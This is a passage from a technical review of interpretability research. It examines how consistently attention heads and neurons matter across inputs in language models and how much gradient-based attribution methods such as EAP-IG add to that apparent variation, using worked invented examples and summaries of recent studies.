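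GradNorm measures sensitivity rather than the effect of removing a head. It may also make heads move through the ranking in groups, because the heads in a layer share a gradient. If a prompt makes that gradient larger in layer 1 than in other layers, all 32 heads in layer 1 can rise together, perhaps without changing order among themselves. Ranking heads within each layer would remove this shared movement, but Akhauri and colleagues do not report rank variance that way.

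### Other measures on the same data

In the invented table, the rank correlation is 0.77 for inputs 1 and 2, 0.83 for inputs 1 and 3, and 0.77 for inputs 2 and 3, an average of 0.79. When no scores are tied, this average follows directly from the average rank variance $\bar V$ of all the heads:

$$\bar\rho = 1 - \frac{M}{M-1}\cdot\frac{\bar V}{V_{\text{random}}}$$

With 5,000 inputs, the factor $M/(M-1)$ is practically 1. If every head in OPT-1.3B had a rank variance of 10,000, the rankings on two inputs would have an average correlation of 0.80. At a variance of 1,000, the correlation would be 0.98. The published plot is therefore compatible with rankings that largely agree, but Akhauri and colleagues don't report the average variance, which is needed to tell whether they do.

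For deciding which heads to skip, the overlap between the top *k* heads on different inputs is more useful, because it shows whether the model would keep the same ones. The average Jaccard overlap in the table is 0.56 for the top two heads, 1 for the top three and 0.60 for the top four. A model that keeps three heads could therefore keep the same three on every input in the table, even if the ranks of the other heads vary. For comparison, two randomly chosen halves of a large set of heads have a Jaccard overlap of about one third.

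The variance of a head's rank can be a very poor measure of whether a model's choice to keep that head changes between inputs. If a model keeps the top 384 of its 768 heads on each input, it always keeps a head that alternates between 50th and 250th place, even though the variance of that head's rank is 10,000. A head that alternates between 380th and 390th place has a variance of only 25, but the model would keep it on some inputs and skip it on others.

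The coefficient of variation uses the scores themselves. It is highest for Q, whose score changes most relative to its average, and low for S, T and U. It is zero for R, which changed rank only because Q fell below it. However, it rises for every head if some inputs shrink all the scores, as happens when the model is confident of the next token. It can become very large for a head whose average score is close to zero.

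### Evidence from newer models

There appears to be no published measurement of head rank variance on a newer model. The closest substitute is *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), which selects important heads separately for each of 32 questions. Across all the questions, the targeted selections include 89 to 99 different heads, compared with 175 to 186 for random selections. The same heads therefore recur more often in the targeted selections, but the combined list is still long.

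*HydraHead* (2026) reports that a ranking of the heads in Qwen3-1.7B stabilizes after about six samples from tests that hide a fact in a long text. That ranking pools the samples, so it doesn't show how much the order changes from one sample to the next. But if the order changed drastically each time, six samples probably wouldn't be enough to stabilize the ranking.

Other studies measure how heads behave rather than how much the output depends on them. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) found that heads' scores for retrieving distant information were highly consistent across documents in two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. But *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the text determines which heads spread their attention widely and which concentrate it. *Polar Sparsity* (2025) counted how often each head was active over 100,000 tokens in OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B. Some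 heads were active much more often than others, but these totals do not measure how a head's rank changes from one token to the next.

### Changes in where a head attends

A head's attention can be steady while its importance changes, and the reverse is also possible. Vig and Belinkov measured steadiness of attention with a score they call attention variability:

$$\text{Variability} = \frac{\sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j\le i} |\alpha_{ij}(x) - \bar\alpha_{ij}|}{2\sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j\le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

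Here $\alpha_{ij}(x)$ is the attention from position *i* to position *j* in sentence *x*, and $\bar\alpha_{ij}$ is its average over all sentences. A head scores 0 if its attention pattern is the same in every sentence, and 0.5 if it puts all its attention on one position in half of the sentences and on another position in the rest. Vig and Belinkov used the first ten tokens of each sentence and left out the null attention to the first token.

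In GPT-2 small, one head in layer 4 scored 0.004 because it almost always attends to the previous token. Many heads in the first layers also follow position rather than content. In OPT-1.3B, by contrast, early heads have high rank variance. The models differ, but both results could hold even within one model, because a head that always attends to the previous token passes on different information each time, and a prediction may or may not depend on that information.

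Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, tested whether a model needs to recompute steady attention patterns. Halfway through training a model with 124 million parameters, they fixed the attention weights of the 25% of heads whose patterns varied least, so that each head used its average pattern for every input. Perplexity was only 0.77% higher than with ordinary attention, and choosing the heads at random nearly doubled that increase. The heads with steady patterns were mostly in earlier layers, consistent with Vig and Belinkov's findings.

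However, the model had to adapt to this change during training. Fixing the same share of heads after training raised perplexity by 8.2%. The steady heads also still contributed to the model's performance. Fixing half of the heads at the midpoint raised perplexity by 2.5%, compared with 3.0% when Li and colleagues removed those heads and trained on the same amount of text. Low variation in attention therefore shows which heads' attention a model can stop recomputing, but does not reliably show which heads can be removed.

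Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, compared each head with a prediction based on the identity of the tokens rather than their positions. From a large sample of web text, they calculated how much attention a head usually pays from one token to another, such as from "was" to "October", and what vector it usually passes on from each token. For a new context, they combined these averages for the tokens present to predict the head's output, $\hat z$. The deviation is one minus the cosine similarity between $\hat z$ and the actual output $z$, so it is zero when they point in the same direction. The difference between them has two parts:

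$$z - \hat z = \underbrace{\sum_t (A_t - \hat A_t)\, v_t}_{\text{unusual attention}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \hat A_t\, (v_t - \mu_t)}_{\text{unusual content}}$$

$A_t$ is the head's attention to token *t* in this context, and $\hat A_t$ is the predicted attention. $v_t$ is the vector the head passes on from that token here, and $\mu_t$ is the usual vector.

In GPT-2 small, the average deviation was 0.29 on ordinary text and 0.37 on prompts with worked examples. It reached 0.46 on random tokens followed by a repeat of part of the sequence, where the model can predict the next token only by looking back at the first copy. Unusual attention accounted for 0.37 of that 0.46. In a separate test that repeated passages of real text, the deviation rose most in an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

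A head can deviate greatly from its usual behaviour without being important. The average deviation was 0.29 both on ordinary text and on random tokens without a repeat. But replacing every head's output with its predicted value raised the loss by 2.36 on ordinary text and lowered it by 0.82 on the random tokens, so the deviations helped the model predict the next token only on ordinary text.

A head can also be important without standing out in such a ranking. When Adler and colleagues ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by deviation, three induction heads were in the top twenty, but the previous-token heads that supply them with information were near the bottom. The researchers averaged each head's output over many contexts before comparing it with the prediction, so errors in single contexts could cancel out. In any one context, the prediction for a previous-token head is poor, because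 the head attends to whichever token comes before. Its attention is almost constant by position but changes with every new pair of words, although the head does the same job throughout.

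## Do neurons vary more than attention heads?

Neurons seem to vary much more than attention heads. Li and Subramani identified the important units separately for each of 1,000 examples of a task, first among attention heads and MLP blocks and then among neurons. Many of the same heads and blocks were important in most examples, but very few neurons were. Part of the difference arises because the main results combine heads with MLP blocks, each of which contains thousands of neurons.

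### A separate circuit for each example

Li and Subramani used six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects (CopyColors), and the Easy and Challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. The five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

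For each example, they scored every unit with EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path between two prompts, and again with RelP, which needs only one modified backward pass. The top *K*% of units form that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's consensus set, $S_P$, contains every unit that appears in at least *P*% of the circuits. Consistency is the average share of a circuit that the consensus set covers:

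$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Suppose three examples have the circuits {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E, F}. With *P* = 50%, the consensus set is A and B. It covers two thirds of the first two circuits and one third of the last, so Reuse is 56%. With *P* = 100%, only A remains and Reuse is 33%.

Units can recur without mattering, so Li and Subramani also zeroed the whole consensus set and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They compared this with the accuracy after zeroing a control set, a random sample of other units with the same numbers of heads and blocks. The consensus set's necessity is the difference between the two accuracies, divided by the model's original accuracy.

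Their last measure is the specificity gap. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task *A* loses when task *B*'s consensus set goes, then

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

A gap near zero means that removing a task's own units hurts performance on that task no more than removing another task's units. The table gives the results for *K* = 10% and *P* = 50%. The Reuse figures are medians over models and tasks, and the others are averages.

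| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Necessity, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Necessity, RelP | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

### How often the same units recur

A Reuse of 3.9% is small, but chance would produce practically zero. If every circuit were a random tenth of the units, a given unit would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 circuits, with a standard deviation of 9.5. It would need to appear in 500 to join the consensus set, which is about 42 standard deviations above the average. These figures are the same whether a model has 200 units or 350,000.

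Because the circuit is very large, even this small share contains many neurons. In a model with 240,000 neurons, the top 10% is 24,000 neurons, and 3.9% of those is more than 900. These recurring neurons matter, since their necessity of about 0.5 means that removing them lowers accuracy by about half of its original level, beyond the drop from removing random neurons.

However, few neurons recur in nearly every example. Reuse for neurons drops below 2% when *P* rises to 75% and is effectively zero at 85%. For heads and blocks under EAP-IG, average Reuse is still 60.8% at *P* = 85% and 38.5% at *P* = 100%, where a unit must appear in all 1,000 circuits.

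A model can have high Reuse before it has learned a task. Li and Subramani tracked the heads and blocks of OLMo-2-1B through its training, with *P* at 95%. Reuse was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, then fell to 26% or less on every task for most of the main training run. Accuracy on addition, ARC and CopyColors was near chance when Reuse was highest, so the early consistency can't reflect a reliable method of solving those tasks. In a final phase of training on selected data, accuracy on CopyColors rose from 38% to 98% and its Reuse rose to about 30%, but Reuse on the sentences about names fell to 7%.

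### Damage to a task's own performance

Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own consensus neurons did far more damage than removing another task's, but for heads and blocks, it made little difference which task's set they removed. The main reason is that different tasks' sets of heads and blocks overlapped more than their sets of neurons. Under EAP-IG, two tasks' sets of heads and blocks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. The neuron sets of different tasks never overlapped by more than 0.19, except those of the two ARC tasks, which draw on the same kind of question.

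The specificity gap doesn't correct for the size of the sets, which varies widely. In Gemma 2 2B, the consensus set for CopyColors has 6,874 neurons, while the other tasks' sets average 1,234, so size may explain part of the CopyColors gap. Size cannot explain the result for ARC Challenge, whose set has only 173 of the model's 239,616 neurons. Removing that set reduced accuracy on ARC Challenge by more than half, while removing another task's set, with about 2,600 neurons on average, reduced it by at most 31%.

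The sentences about names are an exception, because removing their consensus neurons did not reduce accuracy on them. Li and Subramani's test of different units, sparse autoencoder features, suggests a reason. Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that describe the residual stream as a combination of a few learned patterns, called features. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the 256 features that recurred across these sentences left accuracy at 100%. Removing each sentence's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides the probability by at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between sentences. However, the second test removed at least four times as many features, which may explain some of the extra damage.

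On most tasks, features behaved much like neurons. Feature reuse was between 2% and 5% for the ARC tasks and the true-or-false expressions. Addition was the only task where reuse was much higher for features than for neurons, at 41% compared with 4%. The average specificity gap was 28.3% of original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons.

Addition is also an exception among heads and blocks. Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks at *P* = 100% and removed only the units that were in one task's set but not the other's. Removing the units exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, removing the exclusive units hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

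### MLP blocks conceal variation

Under EAP-IG, MLP blocks account for 93.5% of the consensus sets in one Gemma 2 model and 98.5% in the other. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and its average circuit for addition contains 23.7 blocks and 0.3 heads. Any two circuits that contain 24 of the 26 blocks must share at least 22. So when blocks outscore heads, Reuse and overlap between tasks are almost automatically high, and neither is much evidence about heads.

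The specificity gap has the same problem. Zeroing nearly every MLP block will probably ruin a model's performance on any task, whether or not its heads specialise. With RelP, the circuits of the Gemma models contain many more heads, and these models' gaps rise to about 13 points. But the gaps stay near zero in the Llama and Qwen models, so a larger share of heads does not always produce a larger gap.

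Necessity is also hard to interpret for these sets. In Llama-3.2-3B, the consensus set for addition includes all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for the control set. No control set can therefore match its mix of MLP blocks and attention heads, so the necessity score partly reflects the difference between removing blocks and removing heads.

The published counts set limits on Reuse for heads alone. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average circuit for addition has 42 heads, and the consensus set has about 29. Each of those 29 appears in at least half of the circuits, so together they fill between 14.5 and 29 of the 42 places in an average circuit, which puts Reuse for heads between 35% and 69%. For the other five tasks, the lower limits are 36% to 44% and the upper limits are 73% to 87%. Reuse for neurons in this model cannot exceed 30% on any task. Heads therefore recur more than neurons even when the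 blocks are excluded, although less than the combined figure of 88.6% suggests.

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, also found that important heads recur. They studied models from six families reciting memorised passages and replaced one head's output at a time to see how much the recitation changed. The important heads overlapped strongly within one domain of text, and a small subset mattered in most domains.

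### Why larger units look steadier

An MLP block can be important on every input even if different neurons do the work each time. Its output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so its patching score is also a sum:

$$(m' - m)^\top g = \sum_u (n'_u - n_u)\,(w^{\text{out}}_u)^\top g$$

Here $m$ and $m'$ are the block's outputs on the two prompts, $n_u$ and $n'_u$ are the activations of neuron *u*, and $g$ is the average gradient at the block's output. Adding up thousands of neuron scores can make a block look much steadier than its neurons. Each block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons. If their scores varied independently around the same positive average, the block's score would vary 96 times less, relative to its average, than a single neuron's. The actual figure will differ because neurons are not independent, and positive and negative scores can cancel.

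In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) trained switches that could turn off blocks, heads and individual neurons in GPT-2. On prompts like the one about John and Mary, three earlier methods had kept every MLP block. Haider and colleagues removed half of the blocks and 73.6% of all MLP neurons, and the model still chose the right name 95.8% of the time. Almost half of the neurons in the remaining blocks were therefore unnecessary. On a task about completing a year, more than 80% of the neurons in the remaining blocks were unnecessary.

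The models in Li and Subramani's study have about 300 to 1,000 times as many neurons as heads and blocks, but the number of units alone does not seem to determine Reuse. When they switched to sparse autoencoders with four times as many features, Reuse stayed the same on two of the three tasks they checked and fell slightly on the third. A more likely cause is that thousands of neurons have scores close to the cutoff, so small changes determine which ones enter the top 10%.

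Because neurons outnumber heads so heavily, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, calculate overlap separately for each. They also correct for the overlap $J_{\text{random}}$ between random circuits of the same sizes:

$$J_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{J - J_{\text{random}}}{1 - J_{\text{random}}}$$

One study compared how models process the same task as text and as an image. It averaged the results for heads and neurons together, so its figures do not show which varied more, but its correction is useful for interpreting other studies.

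*SelectInfer* (2026), a system for running language models on small devices, reports much steadier neurons than Li and Subramani do. It compares the 40% of neurons most active in different groups of ten prompts. The overlap was 58.6% to 69.5% within a task and 24% to 26% between tasks. If these are Jaccard overlaps, two random selections of 40% would overlap by about 25%. Corrected for chance, the overlap is about 0.45 to 0.59 within a task and roughly zero between tasks. The results support the claim that active neurons depend on the task, but they do not show that different tasks share more active neurons than expected by chance. Pooling ten prompts hides differences between them, so the within-task figures reveal little about single prompts. Activity is also an imperfect measure of importance, because a neuron can be active without affecting the answer.

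Variation also depends on whether a study counts components or the connections between them. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions given to models that rate text. The original and new circuits shared at least 45% of their components in every case, even where the connections between them changed.

Circuits with different connections may still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for copying sequences of rare or common tokens from five Pythia models. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Li and Subramani did not test whether the neurons selected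 for one example would also work on another, so the computation may be the same across examples despite their low Reuse figure.

### A few hundred neurons can be enough

A small fixed set of neurons can control a model's answers on one simple task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They averaged RelP scores over 300 sentence pairs that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, selected the highest-scoring neurons and tested them on 40 new pairs. They counted the same neuron at different token positions as separate neurons.

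The model's preference for the right verb was almost unchanged when about 200 MLP neurons stayed active and all the others were fixed at their average values. Fixing only those 200 at their averages weakened that preference nearly as much as fixing every MLP neuron. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many units when they used the coordinates of the same MLP blocks' outputs instead of neurons.

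This is consistent with low Reuse if the strongest neurons recur more than the weaker ones. Li and Subramani's counts for Gemma 2 2B support that explanation. The table gives the number of neurons in each consensus set at *P* = 50% under EAP-IG, both as a count and as a percentage of one example's circuit, which has 2,396 neurons for the top 1% and 23,962 for the top 10%.

| Task | Top 1% of neurons | Top 10% of neurons |
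|---|---|---|
| Addition | 348 (14.5%) | 851 (3.6%) |
| True-or-false expressions | 332 (13.9%) | 2,862 (11.9%) |
| Sentences about names | 226 (9.4%) | 1,824 (7.6%) |
| CopyColors | 763 (31.8%) | 6,874 (28.7%) |
| ARC Easy | 73 (3.0%) | 460 (1.9%) |
| ARC Challenge | 37 (1.5%) | 173 (0.7%) |

The percentage is higher among the top 1% of neurons for every task, and four times as high for addition. Even in the top 1%, it is well below the percentages for heads, so the weaker neurons account for only part of the variation.

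The same neurons are also likely to recur across the sentences about verbs, because those sentences follow a few templates and depend on the same grammatical distinction. Arora and colleagues' questions about state capitals vary more in content. They traced the model's answer to one question, which asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, to 257 neurons. Some of these respond to Texas or places in it, and others promote the names of capitals. Weakening the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. The Texas neurons probably matter less for a question about Ohio, but one of the neurons that promote capitals affected the model's output on most of the 50 questions. Changing its strength could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

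Groups of neurons could therefore recur even when their individual members change. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, automatically clusters the neurons in a circuit and describes each cluster in words. Measuring Reuse for these clusters would show whether single neurons vary because the model substitutes one for another within a group or because it uses different groups.

### Steady circuits and changing ranks

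The high Reuse of heads is compatible with the rank variance that Akhauri and colleagues measured in OPT-1.3B, where some heads were typically about 100 places from their average rank. Reuse counts only whether a head is above the cutoff, so a head's rank can vary widely below the cutoff without affecting Reuse. A head that always stays in the top 10% of OPT-1.3B's 768 heads is typically at most 38 places from its average rank, so the heads with the highest rank variance either enter and leave the top 10% or always remain below it.

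Li and Subramani also calculate Reuse within one task, whereas Akhauri and colleagues' figures include differences between seven tasks. Such differences can be large for heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG consensus sets for six tasks each contain between 29 and 46 heads, but only three heads are in all six sets. By contrast, 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks are in all six.

The three shared heads seem to have general roles. One puts 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, much like the null attention in GPT-2 small. Another attends mostly to the body of the prompt, especially the digits in additions and the names in sentences about people. The third splits its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and attends strongly to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

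## How much of the variation comes from the measuring method?

Most of the rankings in the last two sections are gradient estimates rather than measurements made by removing components. Some of the variation between inputs may therefore come from the estimation method, and no study has yet determined how much. The method can't explain all of the variation, because exact measurements in GPT-2 small also vary a lot from one input to the next. But gradient scores vary more relative to their size, and the circuits that researchers build from them can change almost completely when the settings change.

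### Three sources of spread

Let $s(x, x')$ be the exact effect of replacing a component's output on input $x$ with its output on a comparison input $x'$. The gradient estimate is $\hat s = s + e$, where $e$ is the error. The variance of the estimates is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat s) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\bar s(x)\big)}_{\text{real change}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{x'}(s \mid x)\big]}_{\text{choice of comparison}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(e) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s, e)}_{\text{gradient error}}$$

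where $\bar s(x)$ is the component's average effect on input $x$ over all suitable comparisons. Most studies use only one comparison for each input, which merges the real change with the effect of that choice. Even exact scores then mix the two.

Gradient errors can depend on the size of the true effect, so the covariance between the error and the true effect matters. If gradients underestimate large effects the most, this covariance is negative and the estimates may vary less than the true effects. An error that is the same on every input can misrank the component every time, but it adds nothing to the variance.

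### Exact effects and gradient estimates

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured the exact effect of each connection between components in GPT-2 small by patching the connections one at a time on every input. They compared these effects with gradient-based estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP). Across inputs, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often close to half its mean, while the standard deviation of its EAP estimate often exceeded its mean.

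The paper is inconsistent about which task these results cover. According to the text, it is the task with sentences like the one about John and Mary, but according to the caption, it is the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes a year that must be later than the one in the prompt. Another figure, in the appendix, covers the sentences about names and has the same description, so the pattern seems to hold on both tasks.

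Méloux and colleagues conclude that gradients add substantial noise to the natural variation. If that noise were independent of the true effects, and both kinds of score had the same mean $\mu$, at most a quarter of the variance in the gradient scores would be real:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)} \le \frac{(0.5\mu)^2}{\mu^2} = 0.25$$

Neither condition holds. According to the captions, the gradient estimates generally have a lower mean and a lower standard deviation than the exact effects, whereas independent noise could only raise the standard deviation. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is higher for gradients because the mean falls by a larger proportion than the standard deviation does.

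The same pattern can arise without any random noise, as in this invented example for one connection:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Gradient estimate | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.28 |

The estimates are far too small, especially for the weaker effects, but they rank the four inputs correctly. The correlation between a connection's exact and estimated scores across inputs would distinguish this case from one in which the estimates are mostly noise, which means and standard deviations cannot do. Méloux and colleagues leave separating estimation error from real variation to future work.

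We also can't infer much about rankings from the ratio, which is the coefficient of variation from the earlier table of six heads. In that table, head P had a value of 0.41 but always ranked first.

### Errors that repeat

Other evidence suggests that gradient errors are not independent noise. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2. A component's error on one set of prompts was strongly correlated with its error on another set. Within a single prompt, the errors of many components had the same sign.

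A measurement error that recurs for one component makes it rank too high or too low on every prompt, so the ranking is wrong but not unstable. An error that shifts all components' scores equally on one prompt doesn't change the order of their signed scores, but it can change a ranking by absolute size, which many studies use.

Zhang and colleagues use both patterns to correct the estimates. On a single prompt, they measure 256 neurons per layer exactly. They sample some of these from across the whole ranking and use the median error in that sample to correct the estimate for every neuron they did not measure. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure the highest-scoring neurons exactly. Both methods already identified the ten most important neurons almost perfectly, so the correction improved the estimated size of the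 scores rather than the top of the ranking.

Zhang and colleagues correct for recurring errors using exact measurements from earlier prompts. For attention heads in two Qwen models, this correction reduced the error in average effects on factual questions by 75% to 79%. But on sentences about names, it increased the error in one of the models by 52%. They suspect selection bias, because they had mostly measured heads with large estimated effects.

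Rankings of all the attention heads by gradient score can still be quite inaccurate. Zhang and Wang compared them with rankings by exact effect, using Kendall's rank correlation, which depends on how many pairs of heads the two rankings put in the same order. The correlation ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B on factual questions. At 0.35, the rankings agree on about 68% of pairs, and at 0.72, on about 86%, compared with 50% by chance. Correcting for curvature improved these figures only slightly, if at all.

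### Circuits from resampled data

Méloux and colleagues also tested whether circuits stay the same when the data change. They used EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. For each task, they drew 100 bootstrap samples, datasets made by picking examples at random from the original data, with repeats allowed. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets of the same kind.

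The average Jaccard overlap between two circuits was 0.561 for bootstrap samples, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. The table breaks these averages down:

| Task | Model | Bootstrap samples | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Years | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Names | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
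| Names | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |

The published averages are not directly comparable, because the average for paraphrases leaves out verb agreement. On the five combinations of task and model that have all three results, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

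Strangely, reusing old examples changes the circuits more than drawing new ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism is more robust. But new datasets bring sampling noise too, so this may not explain the difference. The conditions may also differ in other ways. For Llama-3.2-1B on the sentences about names, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs with bootstrap samples, which reuse old examples, and on only 15% with new datasets.

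Under bootstrap resampling, circuits were less stable in the larger models. On the sentences about names, the overlap was 0.67 in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and below 0.4 in both Llama models. With new datasets or paraphrases, however, GPT-2 small was hardly more stable than Llama-3.2-1B. Its perfect score on verb agreement is probably an artefact of circuit size, since the circuit Méloux and colleagues report for that task under the same method has only one connection. GPT-2 and Llama also differ in design and training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

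Noisy scores only partly explain why circuits change. If the standard deviation of a connection's score equals its mean, averaging over 1,000 inputs leaves a standard error of about 3% of the mean. Even then, a connection whose average is near the cutoff can enter or leave the circuit. But some connections recur reliably. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small while varying several settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections ever appeared, and one connection, from a late MLP block to the logits, was in 91.5% of the circuits.

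### Changes of settings

With the data held fixed, different settings can produce almost entirely different circuits. On the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues changed both how they combined scores across inputs and whether the replacement was an average output or the output on a comparison input. The resulting circuits had 28 and 10 connections and shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. On the sentences about names, two versions of the gradient method produced circuits that shared one connection out of 14, an overlap of 0.071.

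The overlap on the Greater-Than task is more informative, because both circuits matched the full model's answer on about 80% of inputs. Different circuits may therefore carry out the same computation. The low overlap on the sentences about names is weak evidence about how the model works, because every circuit in the comparison gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of inputs. On verb agreement, overlaps with the reference circuit were much higher, at 0.53 or more.

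The choice of comparison input also affects the results. Méloux and colleagues created comparison inputs for GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the token vectors, at strengths from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at a strength of about 0.2. A different result is not necessarily an error, as with the prompts about the Colosseum.

Méloux and colleagues list several limits to their evidence. They calculated exact scores only for GPT-2 small, on two tasks, so the claim that true effects vary in larger models rests on estimates. They tested only circuits found with EAP and its variants, on three tasks with fairly clear rules. Jaccard overlap also counts every connection equally, which could hide a stable core of strong connections.

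### Better estimates and remaining differences

Some of the instability is avoidable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, respond to these results with a method called CEAP, which changes how EAP-IG combines gradients. Both methods move from the comparison input to the actual one in $K$ steps. If $a_k$ is a component's output at step $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient there, the scores are

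$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a_K - a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

Suppose an output rises by 0.1 in the first step, where the gradient is 5, and by 0.9 in the second, where the gradient is 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 1 by the average gradient of 3, giving 3. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the rise in the same step and adds the results, giving 1.4, which is correct if the gradient is constant within each step.

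Wu and colleagues compared CEAP with EAP-IG on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they used each method to find circuits from four separate samples of 1,000 examples. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. At least some of the variation under resampling therefore came from the estimator.

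Better estimates did not remove the differences between prompts. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 verb-agreement sentences, and the circuits formed two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Random errors on individual sentences would not produce these groups, but systematic errors could, because the comparison sentences also change with the template.

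*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) found similar groups without comparison inputs or patching. Its method traces which earlier components cause a head to attend to a particular token. It ranks the candidates using gradients, then removes them from the calculation one at a time and recomputes the attention weight. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, the circuits for the sentences about names clustered by prompt format. The grouping is therefore unlikely to be only an artefact of patching.

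Méloux and colleagues found high overlap under paraphrase, which seems to conflict with these results. One possible explanation is that they averaged scores over whole datasets before choosing a circuit, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

The measure used to evaluate a circuit can also exaggerate differences between inputs. Wu and colleagues calculated unfaithfulness as the gap between the circuit's behaviour and the model's, divided by how much the model's output changes between the comparison input and the actual one. On one sentence, unfaithfulness rose from 0.27 to about 80 as they added connections, although adding connections should normally lower it. Extreme values mostly occurred where the model's output hardly changed, making the divisor close to zero. Without the division, the gap tended to be smaller on those sentences.

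### Testing whether importance depends on the input

A convincing study would run exact ablations on a subsample of components and inputs, then report how well each component's estimated effects follow the exact ones across inputs. The subsample should include low-scoring components. When Zhang and colleagues corrected their estimates using errors from only the highest-scoring neurons, the average error increased in eight of nine settings.

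Researchers could use additional ablations to check the scores that are likely to be wrong. To find these scores, Zhang and Wang divide the estimated curvature correction by the size of the gradient score, and flag a component if the result exceeds 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%, but most flagged components had smaller errors.

The study would also score each input several times with different replacement values, such as zeros, averages and outputs from several comparison prompts. Repeating the calculation with identical settings is not enough, because backpropagation would return almost the same scores, with the same errors.

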